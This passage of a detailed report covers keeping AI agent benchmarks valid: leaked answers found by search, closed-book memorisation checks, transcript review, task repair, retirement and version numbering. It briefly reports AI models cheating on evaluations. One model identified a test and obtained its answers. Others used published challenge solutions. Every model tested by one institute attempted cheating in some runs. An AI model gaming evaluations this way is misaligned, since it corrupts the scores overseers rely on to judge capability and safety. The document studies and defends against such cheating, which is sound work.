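*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first account of agents finding test answers online. The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then checked the agents' sources for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA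 and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

The researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions to rule out that agents did well on them simply because they were easy. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points. Since only about 3% of questions were affected, this lowers the overall benchmark score by about half a point, which matters mainly when the leading models are very close.

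The 3% is a minimum, because the check caught only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. When the researchers restricted searches to pages published before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Later copies and discussions on other sites may therefore have raised scores too. However, the filter also removed legitimate new pages and could miss undated pages.

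Leak rates also depend on the search tool. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

The usual precautions did not prevent these leaks. Many benchmark designers add a canary string, unique text that helps developers find the test and exclude it from training data, but some people who re-uploaded the benchmarks had removed it. Users also needed permission to download Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, but not to download the copies.

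### How much a leak raises the score

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent with complete public logs, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks, and distinguished three grades of leak:

- **Metadata.** The search results include an address that suggests a copy of the benchmark or an exam-preparation site. The researchers detected these by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
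- **Question context.** The agent opens a page with the question's wording or source but no answer. The researchers found the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divided it by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer.** The page contains both the question and its correct answer. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether this was so. A similar question about a different patient didn't count.

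People checked the judge model's work on two benchmarks. On MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real (its precision). On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, all the leaks it flagged were real, and it found 83.3% of the leaks that people identified (its recall). The recall figure is based on at most 12 cases, so the judge model could be missing considerably more than one leak in six.

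Matching addresses alone greatly overstates how often the agent finds leaked answers. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, three quarters of the questions triggered an address match, but the agent found the answer to only a quarter. That was still by far the worst result of the six. The last column below shows the agent's accuracy on all questions minus its accuracy on questions without a metadata leak.

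| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer found | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, no metadata leak | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3% | 90.2% | −2.9 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | +0.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2% | 74.4% | +1.8 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% | −1.5 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8% | 20.8% | +4.1 |
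| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | +3.0 |

The researchers report that leaks inflated performance by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from HLE-149, a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by at most two points. The rest of the difference could easily be chance.

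The subtraction also assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, but the MedMCQA results suggest they aren't. On MedMCQA, the same method implies that leaks lowered the score by 2.9 points, even though the agent got 95% of questions right when it had found the answer. This is probably because agents search longer on hard questions and so have more chances to come across a leaked copy.

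A better estimate of how much leaks raised the MedMCQA score depends on how the agent would have done on the 507 leaked questions without the leak. If it had matched its 90.2% on questions without a metadata leak, leaks added 1.1 points to the overall score. If it had matched its 84.4% on questions where only metadata leaked, they added 2.5 points. If it had done no better than the 72.5% it scored on the whole benchmark without web search, they added 5.4 points. Only a re-run with the leaking pages blocked, like the one by Han and colleagues, could show which estimate is closest.

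A high leak rate doesn't always inflate scores much. On 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. An agent with no leaks on one benchmark can still have many on another. Valyu, which relies more on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are drawn from PubMed articles, Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted 65 leaks for Valyu, though they give the rate as 78% elsewhere.

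### What models know without searching

Blocking pages doesn't stop a model from giving answers it already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions closed-book. That figure counts a question as answered if any of four attempts was right, so the model's accuracy on a single attempt would be lower. The result was also unusually high. Five other models scored between 19.7% and 25.5% by the same measure on BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection.

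The researchers then tested whether agents search for answers or mainly look for confirmation of their guesses. From the BrowseComp-Plus collection, they removed every document that supports an answer and left the distractors. The six models averaged 6.2% when searching this collection and 26.1% with no search tool. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% without search to 8.0% with it. In other runs on BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the agents' queries built on ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, and agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved.

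Different instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book instructions told models to make their best guess, whereas the default search instructions told them to avoid unsupported speculation. The 6.2% also doesn't measure how much memory contributes to an ordinary score, since memory also helps an agent decide what to search for.

To make memory less useful, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each depending on at least one fact less than 90 days old. The facts came from databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports results and earthquakes. The researchers left out well-known events and discarded questions that older pages could answer or that any of three people solved within 30 minutes.

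Every model scored below 2% on these questions closed-book. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that these scores are 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, but the results for individual models show drops of 14 to 36 points. The ranking also changed, with DeepSeek V3.2 last of the 11 on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions.

Later models will learn today's new facts in training, so *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating the benchmark every year. The team plans to give the most advanced models every question without tools, remove the questions that most of the models answer correctly, and have AI agents write replacements based on newer facts. The first version has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. The best model on the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% correctly with tools and 9.0% without.

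The majority rule won't remove a question that only one or two models have memorized, so those models keep their advantage. Maintainers can limit this by publishing each model's closed-book score beside its search score. When they compare two models, they can also check whether the result holds on the questions that neither can answer closed-book.

Replacing questions automatically can also introduce faults. When people checked 400 questions from *EvoBrowseComp* against their supporting evidence, about one in eight failed at least one test, for instance because the question was ambiguous or the evidence contained an error.

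### Whether fresh questions measure the same ability

Fresh questions measure a narrower ability than ordinary ones. People who know a subject well usually search it better, and the same is probably true of agents, so users benefit when they ask about a subject the agent knows. Agents can use much less of that knowledge on questions about obscure recent events. Such questions are therefore better for testing search on its own, but perhaps worse for predicting how useful an agent will be in general.

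The lower scores could also mean that the new questions are harder. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this by giving people questions from both benchmarks and requiring them to try for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, but the new questions may still be harder for agents. For example, all the agents used the same search service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly.

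Limits in the test software can also lower scores. *EvoBrowseComp* allowed each agent 40 tool calls per question. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. Anyone who saw only the first score could conclude that the model can't search, when the problem is that it searches too long.

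Maintainers could check whether new questions are harder for reasons other than freshness by comparing them with older questions written by the same people from the same databases, such as questions about earthquakes last month and in 2022. If agents did better on the older set, mostly on questions they could also answer closed-book, memory would be the likely reason. If they did better even on questions they couldn't answer closed-book, the new facts may be harder to find online.

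### Reviewing what the agent did

Maintainers can't anticipate every leak, so they also need to read the agents' transcripts, which record each run step by step. Anthropic's handling of BrowseComp shows how this can change a published score. In March 2026, a month after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company reviewed its runs with an improved detection system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists two corrections:

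- **Several agents working together.** The system flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems because the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again. Eight were still correct, and the score changed from 86.81% to 86.57%.
- **Single agent.** The system flagged three answers that the original review had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without running them again, and the score changed from 83.97% to 83.73%.

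Anthropic has also reported that in two runs the model identified the test and obtained its answers.

The choice of correction affects the result. The multi-agent score would have been 85.94% if Anthropic had marked all 11 flagged answers wrong, and 86.69% if it had dropped those problems from the total. Re-running the problems is the fairest of the three corrections because it measures what the agent can do without the leak. Marking answers wrong requires no new runs, but it penalizes an agent that could have solved the problem anyway.

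The same review had a larger effect on a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the company marked nine single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It also reran 11 multi-agent problems, and only five were still correct. The multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, which corresponds to seven problems, although the rerun accounts for only six.

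For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic used a block list of fewer than 30 address patterns, covering whole sites and single pages. An AI model then read every transcript for signs of a leak, and people checked the transcripts it flagged. A later, improved review found three cases that the block list and the first review had missed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives more detail about its review method in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three AI models read each transcript along with the task's score, its intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the system reports cases that average at least 5.

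CAISI used this system on old runs of Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security challenges from past competitions. Many of the challenges have published solutions. The system found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution from the internet, and one in which o3 did. It found none for nine other models. People confirmed each case, but the reviewers may have missed others. CAISI also ran the models different numbers of times, so the counts don't show which model does this most often.

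CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't look up solutions. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) recommends stating such rules clearly and enforcing them, because otherwise a score partly reflects how each model interprets an ambiguous task. CAISI also found that reviewers raised fewer false alarms when they knew the intended solution and when the task's rules were clear. But rules alone are not enough. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it in some runs.

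### A routine for each round of tests

Maintainers can combine these methods into six steps. Those who use a fixed document collection can skip most of the work on search-time leaks, but they still need the closed-book check.

1. **Closed-book check.** Run every question several times without tools, and tell the model to guess if it is unsure. Record which questions each model gets right. If a task ends in an action, ask for the information behind it, such as which tent belongs in the basket.
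2. **Source log.** Save the search results and the text of every opened page, because an address alone doesn't show whether the answer was there. If a commercial agent reveals only its final list of sources, treat its leak count as a minimum.
3. **Block list.** Block known copies of the test in both the search tool and the browser, and use the same list for every agent. Run some unaffected tasks with and without the list to see whether it also removes useful pages. Publish only the list's date and size, since the addresses lead to the answers.
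4. **Transcript review.** Search the saved pages for the wording of each task, then have AI models review all the transcripts. People should check every flagged run and a random sample of the others, which gives an estimate of how many leaks the review missed.
5. **Re-run of affected items.** Add the newly found pages to the block list and run all the affected tasks again, including those the agent failed. If only the passes get a second attempt, the score can fall but never rise. Run each task several times if the budget allows, since a single attempt depends partly on luck.
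6. **Corrected score.** Replace the affected results with those from the re-run, and publish the old and new scores with the number of tasks affected. Suppose an agent passed 120 of 200 tasks, and 12 of its runs involved leaks, ten of which were passes. If it passes six of those 12 tasks in the re-run, its score changes from 60% to 58%. If the review catches only five out of six leaks, it probably missed two or three more, and the true figure is closer to 57.6%. The difference could matter if the score is near a threshold for extra safeguards.

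## Checking, repairing and retiring tasks

Tasks may need to change after release because of leaks, or because sites change, block agents or drop functions. If maintainers only delete broken tasks, the benchmark shrinks, but if they rewrite tasks freely, it becomes a different test. The routine in this table combines practices from several benchmarks with some safeguards that most of them lack.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What to record |
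|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled check | Software replays recorded solutions on the live sites, and people re-check stored answers | Nobody: the dates are fixed in advance | Date, tasks tried, tasks that failed |
| Diagnosis | A person finds out whether the site, the answer, the checker or the test setup is at fault | One maintainer | Cause, screenshot, date the fault began |
| Repair | The maintainer corrects the answer or the checker, and rewords the task only if nothing else works | One maintainer, with a second to approve | Old and new version, reason |
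| Replacement | Someone writes a similar task for the same site | Two maintainers, after each has completed the new task | Numbers of the old and new tasks |
| Retirement | The task stops counting toward the score | Two maintainers, under a rule written beforehand | Reason, last date on which the task worked |

Nobody with an agent on the leaderboard should decide which tasks to repair or retire, because removing a task that their agent fails raises the agent's score. Browser Use's developers, for example, dropped 55 WebVoyager tasks that they considered impossible.

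### Replaying recorded solutions

Software can do much of the scheduled check. When people write a task, a recorder saves each click and entry in a successful attempt. Later, a program repeats those steps on the live site and reports any that fail. Repeating the steps needs no AI model, so it costs very little.

To maintain their 542 live tasks, Pan and colleagues saved the type of action for each step, along with the element's place in the page's code, its value and its coordinates on the screen. They also marked 2,439 "key nodes", which are steps that every successful route must include, such as applying the adventure filter in a search for adventure movies. They identified these by web address where they could, because a redesign is less likely to change an address than a button. A program reports failed steps and key nodes that no longer work, and a person then checks the task.

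Pan and colleagues fixed 18 tasks in three months. Each repair took about half the human effort of the original annotation, so together they took about as much work as annotating nine new tasks. At this rate, a year of repairs would take less than 7% of the effort that went into annotating all 542 tasks. Most live benchmarks probably need more repair effort, since Pan and colleagues had left out tasks that mention dates.

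A replay can fail even though the task still works, as it would have after the imaginary shop Northfell moved its weight filter. It can also succeed when the task's stored answer is wrong. After the Heron became the cheapest tent, the recording would still have put the Lark 2 in the basket without an error, so maintainers need to re-check stored answers separately. Recordings should also stop before any step that places an order or posts a message.

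### Trying the task with an AI model

Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, add an AI model for tasks that fail the replay. Their benchmark has 2,524 requests on 317 websites, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", and the agent has to work out the missing details from a user's browsing history. The check, which they designed to run before each round of tests, has up to three stages:

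1. **Replay.** Each request comes from a template with several recorded visits, which end at different items. The request stays if at least three replays reach their final pages.
2. **Attempt by a model.** If fewer than three succeed, a capable model tries the task on the live site. It receives a fully specified version that names the exact book, so it doesn't have to guess the user's taste. The request stays if the model succeeds.
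3. **New target.** If the model fails too, the maintainers try to save the request by changing only the target, for instance to a newer book in the same genre. If that is impossible, they exclude the request and list its number in the next dated version of the benchmark.

The first stage can fail to remove a request for one particular page, such as the book that the user looked at on May 25, after that page has gone. Three recordings that end at other books can keep the request in the benchmark. For such requests, the recording that leads to the right page should have to succeed.

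The second stage is biased against hard tasks, because a model may fail a task that still works. Suppose redesigns break the recordings of 40 tasks in a set of 200, but all 40 can still be done. The model completes 28 of them, and the maintainers drop the other 12. An agent that passed 120 of the 200 tasks, but none of those 12, sees its score rise from 60% to 64% (120 of 188) because the benchmark got easier.

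The bias is worse if the model that checks the tasks is also evaluated on them, because the tasks it can't do are removed and don't count against its score. Yang and colleagues name Qwen3.6-27B as a suitable checking model and also evaluate it.

Naming the target reduces the bias by making a task easier, but it doesn't help much with long tasks. In KNOWS, the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, agents research a topic and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The best agent fully completes fewer than 3% of the 110 tasks, so a maintainer who removed every task it failed would discard nearly the whole benchmark.

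A model's failure is only weak evidence that a task is broken, although its success is good evidence that the task works if the checker is sound. Before dropping a task, maintainers should let strong models from different companies try it several times and then have a person try it. On KNOWS, a person needs a median of 2.3 hours per task. For tasks that long, it is more practical to have the person confirm only that the necessary pages and functions still exist.

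People also mislabel tasks. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, marked customizing a code editor's background as impossible because the editor has no such setting, but agents found an extension that does it.

### Finding the cause

A person can usually find out why a task failed by first opening the site in the test browser, then completing the task by hand, comparing the result with the stored answer, and finally submitting the correct result to the checker. The last step is easy to forget, but it reveals checkers that reject correct results even when the site works and the stored answer is right.

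| What changed | Example at Northfell | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | The weight filter moves into a menu | The replay fails, but a person can do the task | Record the steps again and keep the task. Correct the checker if it relied on the old page |
| Answer | The Heron becomes the cheapest tent | The task works, but the result differs from the stored answer | Add the new answer with its date and rescore the runs made since the change |
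| Function | The shop stops selling online | A person can't do the task either | Remove the task from every agent's score from that date and write a replacement |
| Access | A CAPTCHA appears | The site works in an ordinary browser but not in the test browser | Look for a browser setting that triggers the block. If there is none, leave the site out for all agents and replace its tasks if the block persists |
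| Nothing, but every agent passes | All agents find the tent | The logs show no errors | Look for a leak or a lenient checker. If there is neither, keep the task until the next planned version |

Some faults are present when a benchmark is released. For example, Dong and colleagues found an OSWorld task that asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data. Such a fault affects every reported score, whereas a site closure affects only later runs. The log therefore needs to record when each fault began as well as when someone noticed it.

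Diagnosis is also easier if the checker reports "could not check" separately from "failed". On KNOWS, Comet, the best-performing agent, failed 939 of 2,697 individual checks. In 667 of these, the check ran and rejected the work. Another 114 needed a browsing record that wasn't available for the task, so they can't be used to judge the agent. In the remaining 158, the intended check never ran, most often because the agent had left out the content to be checked.

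### Repairing a whole benchmark

If maintainers let faults pile up, they may eventually have to review the whole benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes such a repair 15 months after OSWorld's release. The researchers had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the release and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. Users still reported about 300 problems, which a team of about ten people took roughly two months to fix. Even if the team spent only a quarter of its working time on the repair, it would have taken about twice as many hours as the original checks.

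Many of the problems came from websites that the tasks used:

- **Changed pages.** The checker had relied on the code of pages that sites later restructured. The team often made it compare web addresses instead and allowed approximate matches.
- **Blocked sites.** Some tasks moved to a similar site, for example from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek. For others, the team routed traffic through proxy servers.
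- **Missing functions.** The site speedtest.net removed an option to export results, which changed what the task required.
- **Expired dates.** Bookings four months ahead became bookings at least eight months ahead.

Other problems were not caused by drift. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, but the checker accepted only one of two ways of treating the blank line between them. The new checker accepts both.

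For most faulty tasks, the team changed only the checker, to keep old and new scores as close as possible. It also labeled tasks that are likely to break again. Both ideas are worth copying. Proxies are more doubtful, because they get around a block that the site's owner may have intended, and they can change where the agent appears to be.

Much of the feedback came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. They know the benchmark well, but they have more reason to report a good run that the checker rejected than a bad run that it passed, so repairs based on their reports will tend to raise scores. Maintainers can compensate by checking a random sample of passes before they publish the repaired version.

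ServiceNow, a business software company, repaired WebArena to correct both wrongly accepted failures and wrongly rejected successes. Its version, *WebArena-Verified*, keeps the original self-hosted sites, but people reviewed all 812 tasks and their reference answers and checkers. Agents now have to state whether they were looking up information, changing something or only opening a page. The original checker passed an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data the task asked for, and the new one fails it. According to the abstract of *WebArena Verified*, the audit reduced wrongly rejected successes by about 11% for the one agent evaluated.

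The new checker works from the agent's answer and a log of the traffic between the browser and the site, so maintainers can correct it again and rescore saved runs without starting the websites. Runs from before the repair will often lack the new answer format or the traffic log, so maintainers can't rescore most of them this way.

Even a repaired benchmark on self-hosted sites can break. *Web$hell* (2026) ran WebArena-Verified without 23 of its 812 tasks because the researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data. Google Drive, where OSWorld's maintainers kept their files, temporarily blocked downloads whenever too many people used them. The scheduled check should therefore also cover the files that a benchmark depends on.

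Without a shared repair, each team repairs the benchmark itself. *Web$hell* also used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites, and dropped every question whose source page was inaccessible or no longer supported the answer. This left 420 questions, a loss of 38% if the researchers started from the full set of 680. A team that checks in a different month will end up with a different set. Teams also change the grading. *Surfer 2* (2025), which reports results on the original WebArena, had five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether an answer was correct.

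XLANG Lab says users seldom send such corrections back because they gain nothing from it. Some even change tasks to get higher scores. The lab now also offers to run agents itself and marks those results as verified, which gives developers a reason to use the shared version.

### How often to check and replace tasks

Benchmarks follow different schedules, partly because they guard against different problems. LiveBench, a general test of language models from 2024, was designed to replace about a sixth of its questions at each update, whether or not they are broken. If the oldest questions always go first, none lasts longer than six updates, which limits the time models have to learn the answers. Dong and colleagues mention Agents' Last Exam, a pool of computer tasks that changes over time, as protection against both outdated tasks and agents reaching the top of the scale.

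Replacing tasks that still work is practical when they are short questions, but a new KNOWS task takes 9 to 18 hours of expert work. Replacing a sixth of the 110 tasks would take roughly 160 to 330 hours each time, and would remove working tasks that link old scores to new ones.

Online-Mind2Web's maintainers instead repair tasks when users report a problem. They keep each new task similar in length to the old one and add a date to its number. This takes little work, but tasks can stay broken for a long time. The *Online Mind2Web* log shows no changes between April 5 and November 3, 2025, and none after January 2, 2026. With 136 live websites, some tasks have probably broken since then and not been repaired. Users probably also report fewer faults as a benchmark ages, so a log with no changes becomes weaker evidence that the tasks still work.

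For most live benchmarks, it makes sense to check tasks on fixed dates but replace them only when there is evidence of a problem. Because tasks on the same site tend to fail together, a check can begin with one task per site, which would mean 136 quick trials on Online-Mind2Web. Maintainers could then replay every task and check the stored answers before each round of tests. They can schedule replacements for the smaller group of tasks that have leaked or that models have memorized.

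### Whether maintainers keep their promises

Many benchmarks come with a promise of maintenance. *Mind2Web 2* commits its team to reviewing tasks periodically, though it gives no interval, and to asking users for feedback. If a website change makes a task much harder, much easier or impossible, the team will update the task or replace it with one of similar complexity and scope.

The KNOWS maintainers modeled their policy on this one in 2026 and made it more specific. They list 23 web addresses and 20 tasks whose stored answers come from websites, and promise to check these by hand. They will also test an automatic check against the manual one and switch only if it proves consistently accurate. They will create a new version for each change and archive the old ones so that earlier results still make sense.

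The KNOWS policy also says only that the checks will take place at "periodic intervals". The time required is a poor reason for not specifying how often. At 15 minutes per address, a round would take less than six hours, which is less than it takes to write one new task. The list also doesn't cover everything that can break. The grading scripts rely on Google's office software, so a change there could affect tasks whose answers are stable. The maintainers have a human-made model solution for each task and could run the grading scripts on these at every check.

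It is too early to judge whether the KNOWS team will keep its promise, but *Mind2Web 2* has a longer record. By June 2026, a year after its release, the changelog on its dataset page listed one change to the tasks, made in October 2025, when the maintainers replaced fixed time periods with relative ones in several of them. That repair was useful, but the changelog doesn't show whether anyone has reviewed the tasks since, because a review that finds no faults produces no change to list. Posting a dated notice after every review, as Cochrane does after every search, even one that finds nothing, would solve this.

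The *Mind2Web 2* paper also says that the team keeps the grading scripts for its test tasks hidden, because developers could otherwise train agents to satisfy them. The maintainers reversed this commitment too when they released the scripts in the October update. Outsiders can now find errors in the grading, but anyone who relied on the scripts being secret has more reason to doubt later scores.

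These are only a few cases, and the Online-Mind2Web log shows that some maintainers do make repairs for months after release. Still, a promise of maintenance without dates gives readers little assurance, because it is hard to tell when it has been broken. The date of the last check is more useful to them.

### Retiring tasks that every agent passes

A task that every agent passes may have no faults, but it no longer helps distinguish between agents. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers plan to revise simple tasks once agents reach top scores.

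Removing easy tasks changes scores even though no agent has changed. Suppose agent A passes 210 of 300 tasks and agent B passes 180, so they score 70% and 60%. If the maintainers drop 60 tasks that both pass, A scores 62.5% and B scores 50%. Both look worse, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12.5. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for agents that score 65% or higher, agent A no longer triggers them.

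Maintainers should retire easy tasks only in a planned new version, all at once, and recalculate old scores on the remaining tasks. They can keep running a few retired tasks, without counting them in the score, to check for faults. If agents suddenly start to fail a task they all used to pass, something has probably gone wrong with the site or the test software.

### Ending a benchmark

A whole benchmark may need to end when agents pass nearly every task, too few tasks still work, or nobody has time to maintain it. Living reviews in medicine stop for similar practical reasons, such as a lack of money. The maintainers may also move on to a successor. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists XLANG Lab's newer benchmark separately from the original OSWorld and describes it as harder. The median time for a skilled person to complete one of its 108 tasks is about 1.6 hours. Giving a successor its own name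 and results page makes readers less likely to mistake lower scores on a harder test for a drop in ability.

Many benchmarks stop being updated without explanation. The team behind Princeton's HAL leaderboard, by contrast, announced a pause on its *Online Mind2Web* page and explained that it is working on measuring the reliability of agents instead. The team also still reports errors. On October 5, 2026, it announced that the listed costs of some agents were exactly twice the true figure because the software had counted the same model responses twice. It had not yet recalculated them. Until it does, readers can't tell which of two agents is cheaper if their listed costs differ by less than a factor of two.

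The note omits when the pause began and whether the tasks still work. It could also mislead readers into thinking that the benchmark itself has stopped. In July 2026, OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, run by the benchmark's creators, was still accepting new results, with outside reviewers grading runs within a few days. But its instructions required o4-mini as the automatic judge, and OpenAI had scheduled that model for shutdown in October.

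Labeling a benchmark "active" is not enough to show that it is still valid. The registry page for AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified* marks the benchmark as active and includes a journal where people can report how the same reference agents score over time. Such reports would be a good way to detect drift, but the journal had no entries, and the registry's own slower compliance check had not yet run.

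A more useful status notice would fit in a few lines at the top of the results page:

- **Status and expiry date**, such as "maintained until March 31, 2027". If nobody renews it, readers can see that it has lapsed.
- **Last full check**, with the number of tasks that worked.
- **Last date on which new scores were comparable** with the old ones.
- **Reason for stopping**, and the name of a successor if there is one.

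The expiry date matters most, because people who abandon a benchmark rarely come back to announce it. Maintainers can renew the date only after completing a check, so the notice expires if they stop checking. After that, old scores remain useful as a record of what agents did at the time, but new runs shouldn't go on the same chart. The tasks, saved runs and old versions should stay available, since researchers may want to rescore the runs or revive the benchmark.

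## Numbering versions and keeping scores comparable

Maintainers change the test whenever they repair, replace or retire a task, so readers need to know which version of a benchmark produced a score. WebVoyager's users patched it themselves, and it has no shared version numbers.

### What happens when teams edit a benchmark separately

Browser Use's developers excluded 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, and Skyvern's developers excluded eight and made others easier. The table uses the task counts and success rates collected in *Emergence WebVoyager* to show how much the exclusions alone could affect the success rates. The last two columns show each rate recalculated over all 643 tasks, in one case as if the agent would have failed every excluded task and in the other as if it would have passed them all.

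| Agent | Tasks used | Reported success rate | If it failed all excluded tasks | If it passed them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81% | 90% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 85% | 86% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Browser Use has the highest reported rate, but it could score lower than Skyvern on the full set. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind can calculate even this range for Operator and Project Mariner, because the number of removed tasks is unknown.

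The teams also graded differently. Browser Use's developers rechecked by hand only the runs that their automatic checker had marked as failed or unclear, so any mistaken passes stayed in the score. Agent-E's developers counted CAPTCHAs as failures, while most other teams didn't report how they handled them.

*Back to Basics* reports one agent's scores on both the full WebVoyager set and its own reduced set. The reduced set leaves out 107 tasks: 48 that earlier teams considered impossible, 43 on a site that blocked the researchers, and 16 with outdated wording. The agent scored 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks, which is about 371 passes. The judge model also passed it on 17 of the removed tasks, which brings the full-set total to 388 passes out of 643, or 60.3%. Removing the tasks therefore raised the agent's score by 8.9 percentage points.

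The same researchers removed 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, and the agent's score rose only from 25.7% (77 passes out of 300) to 26.1% (73 out of 280).

The difference between the two benchmarks follows from a simple formula. Let *r* be the share of tasks removed, *k* the agent's success rate on the tasks kept and *d* its success rate on the tasks removed. Removing the tasks raises the score by

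*r*(*k* − *d*).

The researchers removed 16.6% of WebVoyager's tasks, and the agent's success rate was 15.9% on those and 69.2% on the rest. They removed only 6.7% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, and the agent's success rate on those was 20%, not far below its average. Readers therefore can't correct a score if a team publishes only the number of tasks it removed.

Removing broken tasks raises strong agents' scores the most. If an agent passed 90% of the 536 remaining WebVoyager tasks and the same 15.9% of the removed ones, its score would rise by about 12 points.

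### How large a difference matters

A useful scale for judging such changes is the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary if the maintainers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 60% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. By this standard, the 0.4-point change on Online-Mind2Web is negligible and the 8.9-point change on WebVoyager is large. The real uncertainty is usually greater, because this calculation treats tasks as independent and tasks on the same website tend to break together.

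### A numbering scheme

Software developers often number releases in three parts, such as 2.1.3, and change the first part to warn users that old and new releases may not work together. Benchmark maintainers can use the same system to warn readers that scores from different versions may not be comparable. The table applies this system to the imaginary shop Northfell.

| Change | Number | Example | What to do with old scores |
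|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 1.2.3 becomes 1.2.4 | The answer key still lists the Lark 2 after the Heron became the cheapest tent | Grade the affected saved runs again |
| Minor | 1.2.4 becomes 1.3.0 | A task about sleeping bags replaces the tent task | Compare agents on the tasks that both versions share |
| Major | 1.3.0 becomes 2.0.0 | Agents now shop on a self-hosted copy instead of the live site | Start a new chart, and link it to the old one only through fresh runs |

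The line between minor and major changes is a matter of judgment, but maintainers should draw it before they see how their favorite agents score on the new version. One workable rule is to call a change major if it replaces more than a fifth of the tasks, changes the type of environment, or moves any unchanged agent's score by more than the standard error.

A version number is useful only if it refers to everything that can change a score. Even the task list, the most obvious part, can differ between copies without anyone noticing. *Back to Basics* reports that 16 of its WebVoyager tasks had older wording than another team's copy, a difference found only by comparing the texts. Publishing a hash of the task file, a short code calculated from its contents, would prevent this because changing a single character changes the code.

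| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Exact wording, including any dates that a script filled in, and a hash of the file |
| Environment | For a frozen benchmark, the version of the sites. For a live one, the list of sites and any that blocked the agent |
| Answers | The answer key, with the dates on which each answer was valid |
| Checker | The program or judge model, its instructions and any pass mark |
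| Agent software | The program that runs the model, its settings, and its limits on steps and time |
| Evaluation date | The first and last day of the runs, and the day of judging |

The first four parts belong to the benchmark, but the last two differ from run to run, so maintainers should print them beside each score. The date is essential on a live benchmark because maintainers can't store the websites, and the version number alone doesn't show what the agent saw.

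The checker also needs its own entry in the version record, because teams replace judge models even when they keep the tasks. *Back to Basics* used GPT-4o in place of the retired judge model on WebVoyager. On WebArena-Lite, a reduced version of WebArena, it replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for loosely worded answers on 43 of the 154 tasks. Both substitutions are reasonable, but readers can't tell from the benchmark names that the judges changed.

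### Three ways to compare scores across versions

Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks. In January, agent A passes 180 of them (60%) on version 1. The maintainers then replace 60 tasks, and in July agent B passes 204 of 300 (68%) on version 2. The 8-point difference could come from the agents, the replaced tasks, or both.

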